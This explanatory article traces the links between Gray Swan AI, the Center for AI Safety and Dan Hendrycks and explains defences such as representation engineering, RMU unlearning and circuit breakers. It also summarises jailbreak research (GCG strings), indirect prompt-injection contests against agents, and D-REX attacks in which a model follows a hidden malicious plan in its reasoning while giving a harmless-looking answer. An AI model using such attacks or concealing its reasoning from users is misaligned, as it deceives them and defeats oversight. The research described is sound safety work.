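# Gray Swan AI's ties to the Center for AI Safety and Dan Hendrycks

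## The two organisations and the people who link them

Gray Swan AI is a company in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, that tests artificial intelligence (AI) models for weaknesses and sells software to protect them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that does research and advocacy to reduce large-scale risks from AI. They are separate organisations, but some researchers have worked with both, and techniques behind Gray Swan's first products came from research that people from the two groups did together.

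The overlap became a public issue in July 2024. CAIS's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, was then co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, while Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, held a stake in Gray Swan. Nine days after its public launch, Gray Swan announced that he would give up the stake. Hendrycks and Andy Zou, who later co-founded Gray Swan, were already writing papers together in 2020, before either organisation existed.

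### The Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022, the year Hendrycks completed a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. It was small at first, with a little over a dozen employees according to TIME's 2023 profile *Dan Hendrycks*.

CAIS's work covers research, field-building and advocacy. The research consists largely of papers and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. Field-building means helping other people do safety research. Running large models is expensive, and many researchers outside industry cannot afford it, so CAIS gives them free time on a cluster of 80 A100s, a type of Nvidia chip for AI work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*. A paper may therefore acknowledge CAIS for computing even though nobody there helped write it.

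CAIS's best-known advocacy work is a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of AI professors signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers.

CAIS has since grown and moved closer to government. In June 2026 it appointed Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to the new post of president and set up a Frontier Security Institute in Washington to work with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. Hendrycks remains executive director. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) lists AI wellbeing and political manipulation by AI among CAIS's current research topics.

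### Gray Swan AI

Gray Swan grew out of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), also in Pittsburgh, and launched publicly on 16 July 2024. Its business is based on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI model to find ways to make it misbehave. Much of that work is a search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak can be a clever story, a piece of role-play, or a string of text that works when added to many different requests. The CMU researchers who later started the company found strings of this last kind in 2023, according to CMU's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*.

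The company now has three main products. Shade automatically attacks a customer's AI system and reports its weak points before the system goes into use. Cygnal monitors a system while it runs and blocks behaviour that breaks the customer's rules. Arena is a public platform where people compete for prize money by breaking AI models.

Gray Swan uses attacks from Arena to train the models behind Shade and Cygnal. Cygnal is easy to confuse with Cygnet, a language model that Gray Swan (2024) offered alongside Shade in its launch post, *Systems online*. Cygnet was an altered version of Meta's Llama 3, and the company presented it as an illustration of how resistant to attack a model could be.

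Arena opened in September 2024, when most AI products were chatbots. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, said in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that contestants in the first competition jailbroke models from every developer. They broke some Chinese open-source models within minutes, and usually broke the best-defended American ones within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

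The contests have since moved on to agents, AI systems that browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page the agent will come across, a technique called indirect prompt injection. The competition that opened in October 2026 offered $300,000 for such attacks, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI.

Some of those sponsors are also the company's customers. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, reported more than 20 customers, a mix of large enterprises and frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Link named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of the platform, and Kahn adds Google DeepMind. According to Link, Gray Swan is cited in 11 recent system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested new models. Link was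 writing the company's own funding announcement, so its superlatives warrant some scepticism, but anyone can check the citations because system cards are public.

Gray Swan also publishes free test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in late 2026. One benchmark measures how well a model's safeguards resist attackers seeking help with chemical weapons. A single attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance of getting past those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

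CAIS also produces public benchmarks of dangerous behaviour. The company and the nonprofit work on overlapping problems, but so do many other groups in AI safety, so this overlap is poor evidence that work passed from one to the other. The careers of the people involved are more informative.

### Four researchers

Hendrycks took his doctorate at Berkeley under Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, according to *Dr Dan Hendrycks*, a biography from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI. Outside safety research, he is known for the GELU, a small mathematical function that many large neural networks use, and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that became a standard measure of language models. He wrote the MMLU paper as a student, and Zou was a co-author.

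Zou also studied at Berkeley, for his bachelor's and master's degrees, whereas Hendrycks was a doctoral student there. Zou's homepage lists Song and Steinhardt as his Berkeley advisers, and both also supervised Hendrycks. Zou then moved to CMU for a doctorate under Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson.

Kolter joined the CMU faculty in 2012, after a doctorate at Stanford and a postdoctoral fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and now directs the machine learning department. Since August 2024 he has also sat on the board of OpenAI, where he chairs the safety and security committee. He and Fredrikson were both associate professors at CMU when the 2023 jailbreak work appeared. According to Link, the two had spent over a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack. They founded Gray Swan with Zou, their doctoral student, so his thesis supervisors were also his business partners.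 In its first year or so, the company is hard to separate from the CMU research group.

Zou is the one who trained in both groups, and he kept working with Hendrycks after moving from Berkeley to Pittsburgh. He was the first author of a 2023 paper on representation engineering, a way of reading and changing a model's behaviour through the patterns of numbers inside it. Song, Kolter, Fredrikson and Hendrycks were co-authors. So was Zifan Wang, a CMU graduate who worked on the 2023 jailbreak study and could have been another link. But of the four, Zou's career best shows how ideas could have travelled between CAIS and Gray Swan.

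### Who founded which organisation

Standard accounts of CAIS name Hendrycks and Zhang as its founders, though TIME mentions only Hendrycks. Some online databases also call Zou a co-founder, but neither of the two web pages they cite supports this. One, Zou's homepage, lists his degrees, advisers, papers and past as a semi-professional table tennis player, but no role in founding CAIS. The other, *Andy Zou*, is a profile on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and gives only CMU as his organisation.

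Omissions like these are weak evidence on their own, because people leave things off their homepages. Still, the latest dated news on Zou's homepage is from July 2023, the year after CAIS began, so he could have mentioned CAIS there. His author biography in AI Frontiers' *Andy Zou*, which accompanies an April 2025 article, also omits CAIS. It describes him as a CMU doctoral student and as co-founder and chief technology officer of Gray Swan.

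Still, calling the databases' claim false would go too far. Gray Swan's launch post said that its leadership included two CMU faculty members and "two founders of the Center for AI Safety", but named none of the four. The faculty members are surely Kolter and Fredrikson. One of the CAIS founders is almost certainly Hendrycks, because Brandon Gorrell (2024) reported on the news site Pirate Wires that same week that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as a co-founder.

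The remaining person could be Zhang or Zou. If it was Zhang, the company's description of its leadership left out Zou, one of its own co-founders. If it was Zou, the description covers everyone, and somebody at Gray Swan regarded him as a founder of CAIS, perhaps in the loose sense that he had been there from the start. Zou seems more likely, but this is a guess, because the marketing material doesn't name the person. It is safer to describe Zou as a co-founder of Gray Swan who wrote papers with the director of CAIS.

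The list of Gray Swan's founders has also changed over time. Nobody disputes that Fredrikson and Kolter are founders. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists the company's current leaders and gives only these two the title of co-founder, with Fredrikson as chief executive and Kolter as chief scientist. Zou is not on the list, which suggests at most that he no longer holds a senior post. It does not change the fact that he helped start the company.

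Hendrycks's status is harder to establish. Gray Swan's website listed him as a co-founder in mid-July 2024, but on 25 July the company was calling him an advisor. Gray Swan therefore has two, three or four founders, depending on the date of the record and how "founder" is defined. An organisation can give that title to whomever it chooses. The title carries no fixed shareholding or duties, and a founder can keep it after leaving or selling their shares.

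### Kinds of tie

The ties between CAIS and Gray Swan are of five kinds, and they call for different evidence.

- **Shared methods** are techniques that appear both in research from one group and in the products or research of the other. To establish one, it takes a comparison of how the two things work. A similar name or a common topic is not enough.
- **Shared authorship** means that people from both groups put their names to the same paper. It shows that they collaborated on that piece of work, though seldom who did what.
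- **Affiliation** is the organisation that an author names on a paper. It need not mean employment, let alone ownership. Students, visitors and part-time fellows all give affiliations, and one author can give several.
- **Ownership** is a financial stake in the company, usually shares. CAIS, as a nonprofit, has no shareholders, so on its side there is nothing of this kind to own.
- **Unpaid advice** is help without salary or shares. Hendrycks moved to this footing when he gave up his stake, as Gray Swan (2024) announced in its statement on SB 1047. He has similar arrangements elsewhere: he advises xAI for a symbolic salary of one dollar and holds no equity in it.

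Dawn Song co-wrote the 2023 representation engineering paper with the three CMU researchers who started Gray Swan and with Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. This is good evidence that she contributed to the research, but no evidence that she owns part of Gray Swan, works for CAIS or advises either of them. Hendrycks's papers with Gray Swan's founders are likewise no evidence that he owned part of the company. He did at one time hold a stake, which is established by the company's own statement that he was giving it up.

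A person can also hold shares in a company without contributing to its research, and an unpaid adviser may have a good deal of influence on it. Some of these ties are easier for outsiders to check than others. Author lists and affiliations are public and dated, but a private US company does not normally have to publish its list of shareholders, and advice can leave no written record.

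## The methods they developed together

Gray Swan's first language model, Cygnet, came out of a series of papers from October 2023 to June 2024. The papers include formulas and test results, so an outsider can see which parts of the later work came from the earlier work.

The CMU jailbreak study of July 2023 introduced an attack called GCG. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* describes GCG as the first fully automated method for jailbreaking large language models. The same page lists representation engineering, HarmBench, WMDP and circuit breakers as Gray Swan research, although all four papers came out before the company's public launch.

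### Representation engineering

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are the model's representation of the text. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed studying the overall patterns in these numbers. Most researchers who looked inside models at the time were tracing single neurons and the connections between them, which is slow work and had mainly explained simple behaviour.

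Their method for finding a concept in the numbers has three steps. For honesty it works like this:

1. Design the stimulus. The researchers take a set of true statements and present each one to the model under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. Everything else stays the same.
2. Collect the activity. They record the model's representation at each token of the statement, under both instructions.
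3. Fit a linear model. They subtract one recording from the other in each pair, then use principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. This direction is the "reading vector" for honesty.

To score new text, the researchers multiply its representation by the reading vector, number by number, and add up the results (a dot product). A high score means the representation points in the "honest" direction. On examples the researchers had held back, the score told the two instructions apart with over 90% accuracy. Between 5 and 128 stimuli are usually enough to find a vector.

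The vector may track more than honesty. When Zou and colleagues used the score to detect lies, it also flagged passages in which the model only discussed what might happen if it lied.

High accuracy shows only a correlation, so they also changed the model's representations directly. Adding the honesty vector while the model was writing made its answers honest, even when the prompt asked for a lie. Subtracting the vector produced false answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly, such as which mountain is the highest in the world. These results are much better evidence than accuracy that the vector affects what the model does.

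A fixed vector shifts every input in the same way, so the researchers tried two alternatives. The first, a contrast vector, is calculated separately for each input. The model processes the input with an honest prompt and a dishonest one, and the difference between the two representations becomes the shift. This works well but needs over three times as much computing whenever someone uses the model. The second, Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), does the extra computing during training instead. It adds small sets of weights, called adapters, and trains them until the model produces the shifted representations by itself.

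The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 35.9% without any intervention and 54.0% with contrast vectors. This headline gain of 18.1 percentage points required substantial extra computation when running the model. LoRRA required almost none and raised the score to 47.5%, a gain of 11.6 points. The circuit breaker work later reused LoRRA.

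### HarmBench

Representation engineering offered a way to change a model's behaviour, but it was hard to tell whether one defence against jailbreaks was better than another. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. Changing only the number of tokens a model generates before scoring could shift the attack success rate (the share of attempts that get the harmful output) by up to 30%.

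HarmBench standardized these choices. It has one list of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 that use only text and 110 that include an image. Every model generates up to 512 tokens, and the same classifiers are used to judge whether an attack succeeded. An attempt counts as a success if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even if it does it badly, so that a weak model doesn't look safe just because its malware has bugs. Developers may tune their methods on 100 of the behaviours and must leave the other 410 for the final test.

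The first HarmBench comparison covered 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked on all of them. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still recommends HarmBench for developing attacks and defences side by side.

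Mazeika and colleagues also built a defence called R2D2. It uses adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks while it is being trained. R2D2 trained against GCG and was then very robust to it, but improved less against other kinds of attack. It later became the baseline for judging circuit breakers.

### RMU

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) took a different approach to misuse. They developed an "unlearning" method to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that a jailbreak would have little to extract. To measure that knowledge indirectly, they wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security.

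Later researchers took the method Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) from this work. RMU trains a model on hazardous and ordinary text at once, with a separate loss (a number that training tries to make small) for each. On hazardous text, the loss is the distance between the model's representation and a target, c·u. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes u as a random direction that stays fixed during training and c as a number that sets how far to push. On ordinary text, the loss is the distance from the original model's representation, so training scrambles the representations of hazardous text while keeping the others close to the original.

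One version of the WMDP paper describes a closely related method called CUT, which computes its direction from prompts instead of choosing it at random. It takes the model's representation of a prompt such as "You are a novice at" some dangerous subject, subtracts the representation of the matching "expert" prompt, and pushes the model's representations along the difference. Representation engineering inspired this step, but unlike a contrast vector, the direction depends only on the named subject and not on the text the model is processing. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

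Later work also criticised the random target. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods of this type for disturbing representations without regard to the features in them. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a meaningful vector can replace the random one, since RMU with a vector for truth as its target still removed the hazardous knowledge and also made the model more truthful. The random direction seems to have been a convenience, and the circuit breaker researchers had already dropped it in 2024.

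### How circuit breakers work

Once a jailbreak gets past a model's refusal, little stops the model from completing the harmful answer. Adversarial training blocks the attacks that developers have thought of. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) instead targets the representations a model forms while producing harmful text, on the theory that these are much the same whichever attack triggered them.

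The training uses two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, which the researchers generated with an uncensored language model. They removed examples that closely resembled HarmBench's standard behaviours, to keep the test out of the training data. Because Llama-3 already refuses most such requests, they dropped the requests for that model and kept only the harmful answers. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama-3 it also includes examples of proper refusals, so that training does not weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

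Two copies of the model process every example. One is the frozen original, and the other has LoRRA-style adapters that training can change. On the circuit breaker set, the formula compares the direction of their representations:

rerouting loss = ReLU(cosine similarity between old and new representations)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so a cosine of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.8, and training pushes the new representation further from the old one. At a cosine of −0.2 the loss is 0 and the pushing stops. The aim is a right angle, where the new representation has no component in the old direction. Pushing on to −1 would be pointless because an opposite representation is the old pattern with its signs reversed.

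On the retain set, the formula measures how far the representation has moved:

retain loss = distance between old and new representations

Training minimises the sum of the rerouting loss, weighted by α(1 − t/2T), and the retain loss, weighted by αt/2T, where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α sets the overall strength. Zou and colleagues used 150 steps, with α = 10 for Llama-3 and α = 5 for Mistral.

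| Point in training | Rerouting weight | Retain weight | Weights for Llama-3 (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | α | 0 | 10 and 0 |
| t = T/2 | 0.75α | 0.25α | 7.5 and 2.5 |
| t = T | 0.5α | 0.5α | 5 and 5 |

For Llama-3, a harmful example with a cosine of 0.8 would add 8 to the total at the start of training, 6 halfway through and 4 at the end. An example with a cosine of −0.2 would add nothing. So training begins by breaking the harmful representations almost regardless of side effects, then gradually gives more weight to keeping normal behaviour intact. It takes about 20 minutes on one A100 chip.

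The rerouting loss does not specify what the model should produce instead of a harmful answer. Once a harmful answer begins, the output may turn into a refusal or nonsense.

### What came from where

Much of this comes from the earlier papers. Representation engineering supplied the basic idea of training a model through its representations, as well as LoRRA, which Zou and colleagues name in the heading of their algorithm. RMU supplied the pairing of one loss that disrupts unwanted representations with another that preserves the rest. Zou and colleagues describe their work as an expansion of RMU into a family of techniques.

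The new method differs from RMU in its target. RMU uses a random direction whose strength needs careful tuning, and training failed to converge when the researchers put RMU's loss into their own set-up. Drawing a new random vector at each step worked, provided its entries were positive, but the resulting model was less robust than one trained with the cosine loss.

For their tests, the researchers took the harmful requests, many of the attacks and the classifier used to judge the answers from HarmBench. They also used its validation examples to choose their training settings. Overlapping groups of people produced the method, the benchmark and the main rival defence, R2D2. This overlap is no reason to dismiss the results, because HarmBench is public and the researchers checked the classifier's output by hand, but it makes tests by outsiders more valuable.

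### The 2024 results and Cygnet

The attack success rates below are averages over ten tests, nine using attacks and one using plain harmful requests. MT-Bench measures how well a model converses and follows instructions. The last column shows what share of 500 harmless requests from real users each model refused.

| Model | Average attack success | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
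| Llama-3-8B, original | 38.1% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 6.2% |
| Cygnet | 0.8% | 8.21 | – |
| Mistral-7B, original | 76.7% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B, adversarial training (R2D2) | 31.7% | 6.00 | 10.6% |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 3.4% |

Circuit breakers cut successful attacks by about 90% on both models and barely changed their MT-Bench scores. The drawback was an increase in refusals, which nearly tripled on Llama-3, though from a low base.

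Adversarial training may not be the only reason R2D2 scored lower on MT-Bench, because R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral, whereas circuit breakers were added to a version already trained to follow instructions. R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, the attack it had trained on, which succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2 and 11.2% against circuit breakers. It was weaker against attacks it had not trained on, such as TAP, which succeeded 68.7% of the time against R2D2 and 17.5% against circuit breakers. This supports the paper's central claim that acting on harmful representations generalises better than training against particular attacks.

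The method also worked in other settings. On a model that also accepts images, it cut the success rate of an image attack from 91.0% to 14.3%. In a test with AI agents, the researchers forced Llama-3 to begin harmful tool calls, and the method cut the share it completed from 82% to 14%.

They also tried reading the model's representations without changing them. A small classifier checked each token for signs of harmful processing and stopped the output if it found any. Across five tests on Llama-3, the best classifier reduced the average attack success rate to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The attackers did not know about the classifier, and the 6.8% rate would probably have been higher if they had.

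This paper introduced Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations, so the drop from 3.8% to 0.8% cannot be credited to circuit breakers alone. Zou and colleagues report that Cygnet reduced harmful output by roughly two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. The averages give a factor of about 48 (38.1 divided by 0.8), which is still a large improvement. Cygnet scored zero on nine of the ten tests, and its average comes entirely from a 7.9% success rate on the tenth.

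In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler showed in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original evaluation of circuit breakers had overestimated their robustness.

### How the method has held up

Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were small models even in 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026. Researchers still use circuit breakers as a baseline, with mixed results.

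In September 2026, two teams with rival defences tested circuit breakers against GCG and got very different results. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found attack success rates of 0% on Llama-3 and 1% to 2% on Mistral. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), circuit breakers raised the share of safe responses on Mistral from 44% to 74% but lowered it on Llama-3 from 84% to 65%. That drop is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. *From Detection to Refusal* describes circuit breakers as steering inputs toward a fixed refusal direction, an option Zou and colleagues left for future work, so the test may have involved a different version of the method. The 65% figure deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

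The more serious criticism is that circuit breakers can make a model answer harmless requests with garbled text. Wertheizer and colleagues found that, on prompts that sound risky but are harmless, circuit breakers garbled 77% of responses on Llama-3 and 22% on Mistral. MT-Bench scores, which had looked reassuring in 2024, barely reflect the problem, falling by only 0.18 points on Llama-3 and 0.01 on Mistral. Tests that look for refusals can also miss it, because garbled text contains no refusal.

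This result probably differs from the 6.2% in the 2024 paper because of the prompts, since the 2024 check also counted garbled text as a refusal. The 2024 requests were a sample of everyday use, while the 2026 ones were close to the line between harmful and harmless, where a method that scrambles harmful representations is most likely to scramble harmless ones by mistake. Wertheizer and colleagues trained the circuit breakers themselves and had a competing method to promote, so 77% may be an overestimate. But some of the effect is probably real, because the loss pushes representations away from their old direction without giving them a new one, which naturally leads to garbled text.

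Circuit breakers can also stop working when a model is trained further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared them with removing hazardous biology texts from a model's training data. They chose circuit breakers because an earlier comparison had found them the best available method for resisting tampering. The two defences performed about equally well at first. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, with no harmful intent, quickly disabled the circuit breakers, but the data filtering held. This matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can control such changes.

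O'Brien and colleagues also found that circuit breakers worked better than filtering when a user pasted hazardous material into the prompt. Filtering did nothing to prevent a model from using pasted material that it had never seen in training. Models with circuit breakers mostly failed to answer questions about dangerous biology, even when the prompt included the relevant passage. Combining the two defences worked better than using either alone, but none of the models withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

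## What the author lists and affiliations show

The papers behind these methods also show who worked with whom and when. The earliest for Hendrycks and Zou is from September 2020. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 questions that students collected by hand. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 43.9% of them correctly. Hendrycks and Zou both listed UC Berkeley as their affiliation, two years before CAIS was founded and nearly four years before Gray Swan launched.

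Zou's homepage, which has no entries after 2023, lists nine papers, eight of them written with Hendrycks. Most of the eight have little to do with jailbreaks. In one, the researchers built text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. In another, they used pictures of fractals to make image classifiers more reliable, and in a third, they tried to forecast world events from news articles.

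Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, who supervised Hendrycks and Zou at Berkeley, co-authored six of the eight papers, so those six could reflect a shared laboratory as much as a partnership between the two men. The two papers from 2023 are better evidence of a partnership, because Steinhardt co-authored neither and Zou had moved to CMU by the second, on representation engineering. That second paper is also the only one on the homepage that Hendrycks, Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson all co-authored.

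### From CAIS to Gray Swan

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a jailbreak study from July 2023, is the only paper on the homepage that doesn't list Hendrycks as an author. But Zou listed both CMU and CAIS as affiliations, and Zifan Wang listed only CAIS.

CAIS was more prominent on the next two papers. Zou and colleagues' October 2023 paper on representation engineering has 21 authors, 11 of whom listed CAIS as an affiliation, including Hendrycks and Zou. Zou also listed CMU, as did Kolter and Fredrikson. HarmBench, from February 2024, has 12 authors. Seven listed CAIS, including Zou, who again listed CMU as well. Kolter and Fredrikson were not authors. Nobody on either paper listed Gray Swan.

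The circuit breaker paper came out in June 2024, a month before Gray Swan's public launch. Nine of its ten authors listed Gray Swan as an affiliation, and the tenth, Long Phan, listed CAIS. Zou also listed CMU and CAIS, and Hendrycks also listed CAIS.

According to footnotes in Zou and colleagues' paper, Zou and Fredrikson did the work "while at Gray Swan AI" and Kolter did it "in advising capacity". Hendrycks has neither footnote, so the paper ties him to the company without describing his role. Gray Swan also calls Kolter a co-founder, so someone could evidently be an advisor and a founder at the same time. Hendrycks may also have held both roles. In July 2024 the company called him a co-founder and then, within days, an advisor.

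The contact address and the location of the code also changed from paper to paper. For the representation engineering paper, Zou gave a CMU email address and kept the code in a personal GitHub account. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues gave a University of Illinois address and put the code in CAIS's account. For the circuit breakers paper, Zou gave a Gray Swan address, and the code went into the company's account.

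Research that began at CAIS and CMU therefore continued at Gray Swan, with some of the same people. That does not mean CAIS gave Gray Swan anything, because Zou was first author of both the representation engineering and circuit breaker papers and could have brought the ideas with him.

### After July 2024

Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan in July 2024 but has since published at least four papers with its founders: *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), *D-REX* (Krishna, Jones and colleagues, 2025) and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The table lists them alongside the main earlier joint papers.

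| Paper | Date | Zou signed for | Hendrycks signed for | Did Kolter and Fredrikson sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley | Neither |
| Representation engineering | October 2023 | CAIS, CMU | CAIS | Both |
| HarmBench | February 2024 | CMU, CAIS | CAIS | Neither |
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | Gray Swan, CMU, CAIS | Gray Swan, CAIS | Both |
| AgentHarm | October 2024 | Gray Swan, CMU, CAIS | Gray Swan, CAIS | Both |
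| Security Challenges | July 2025 | see below | see below | Both |
| D-REX | September 2025 | CAIS, CMU, Gray Swan | CAIS | Both |
| A Definition of AGI | October 2025 | CAIS, Gray Swan, CMU | CAIS | Neither |

*Security Challenges* lists Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as its main affiliations. A footnote adds CMU, the University of Oxford and CAIS, and the CAIS affiliation most likely belongs to Hendrycks, Zou or both.

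AgentHarm appeared about three months after Hendrycks gave up the stake, but it still lists Gray Swan as his first affiliation and CAIS as an additional one. Andriushchenko and colleagues quote prices from September 2024, so they were still working on the text then, and a long publication delay doesn't explain the affiliation. Hendrycks may have kept it as an unpaid adviser, or perhaps nobody thought to change it. D-REX, a year later, lists him under CAIS alone. Zou still listed CAIS as an affiliation in October 2025, although his online biographies omit it.

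Three of the four papers cover topics close to Gray Swan's business. AgentHarm tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful requests. The researchers wrote 110 tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, and made 440 versions by varying the detail and adding hints. In one task, the agent must find a forger on the dark web and email an order for a fake passport. The tools are simulated, so no email is sent. An agent earns credit for the steps it completes, so a jailbreak scores badly if it leaves the agent too incoherent to do the task. Many leading models complied with openly malicious requests without any jailbreak, and a jailbreak template written for chatbots worked on agents after minor changes.

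*Security Challenges* reports on a contest that Gray Swan ran on Arena in March and April 2025. Contestants tried to make 22 models break their operators' rules in 44 simulated settings. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and the prizes totaled $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives a success rate of 12.7%, which is higher because it is calculated per user session, and a session can contain many attempts. Indirect prompt injection worked best, with a success rate of 27.1% by the same measure, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

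Gray Swan and its partners then selected 4,700 strong attacks as a benchmark and ran them on 19 models. Within 10 to 100 tries, most models broke their rules in nearly every setting. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on less robust ones. More capable models were not reliably safer, though all of these models are well behind those of late 2026.

D-REX also came out of a red-teaming contest. Contestants planted instructions that made a model follow a malicious plan in its written reasoning while giving the user a harmless-looking answer. In one scenario, a model posing as a neutral history assistant had to subtly encourage conspiracy theories. The contest produced 8,162 examples. Attacks written for a particular model succeeded 28% to 42% of the time. On a random sample of 500 prompts from the whole contest, success ranged from 0.2% against Amazon's Nova Pro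 to 42% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the nine authors, including the first, worked at Amazon, so Nova Pro's result would be more convincing if it came from an outside tester.

*A Definition of AGI* is further from the company's work. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Zou was the only author to list Gray Swan as an affiliation. The paper has 33 authors from 30 institutions, so it is weak evidence that any two of the authors worked closely together.

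Gray Swan's research page has four papers from April 2025 to March 2026 that list Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson as authors but not Hendrycks. Three of them deal with safer training data, attacks on robots, and how AI agents compare with the professionals companies hire to break into their networks. The fourth, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, describes another public competition, in which a successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. Hendrycks co-wrote the 2025 competition paper but not this one, which is a small change because he did not co-write the 2023 jailbreak paper either.

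The last paper listing both Hendrycks and Zou appears to date from October 2025. Neither Gray Swan's research page nor CAIS's *Work overview* shows a joint paper from 2026. CAIS's page features an April 2026 study of AI wellbeing that lists Hendrycks but not Zou. This is weak evidence that they have stopped working together, because both pages are incomplete. Gray Swan's page omits *A Definition of AGI*, which both men co-authored, so it could easily omit others, and CAIS features only a selection of its papers.

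### Who paid for the work and who did it

The clearest sign of CAIS support is in the 2023 jailbreak paper, where Zou and colleagues thank CAIS for the computing they needed to run many of the experiments. They also credit funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation. Gray Swan now presents the paper's attack as its own research.

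The Center for AI Safety also lists HarmBench, representation engineering and MACHIAVELLI (a 2023 test of ethical behaviour in text games) among the projects that used its cluster. One of its descriptions says the cluster has 256 A100 chips, and another says 80. Use of the cluster is only a loose tie, because many of the other projects, such as one on detecting Android malware, have no connection with Gray Swan.

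There is no such evidence for the circuit breakers paper. Zou and colleagues thank five people for feedback but don't mention funding or computing support. The paper is also missing from CAIS's list of supported projects, but CAIS refers readers to Google Scholar for more, so the work may still have used its computers. Training took about 20 minutes on one chip, so it would hardly have needed a cluster, though testing the models against so many attacks would have taken longer.

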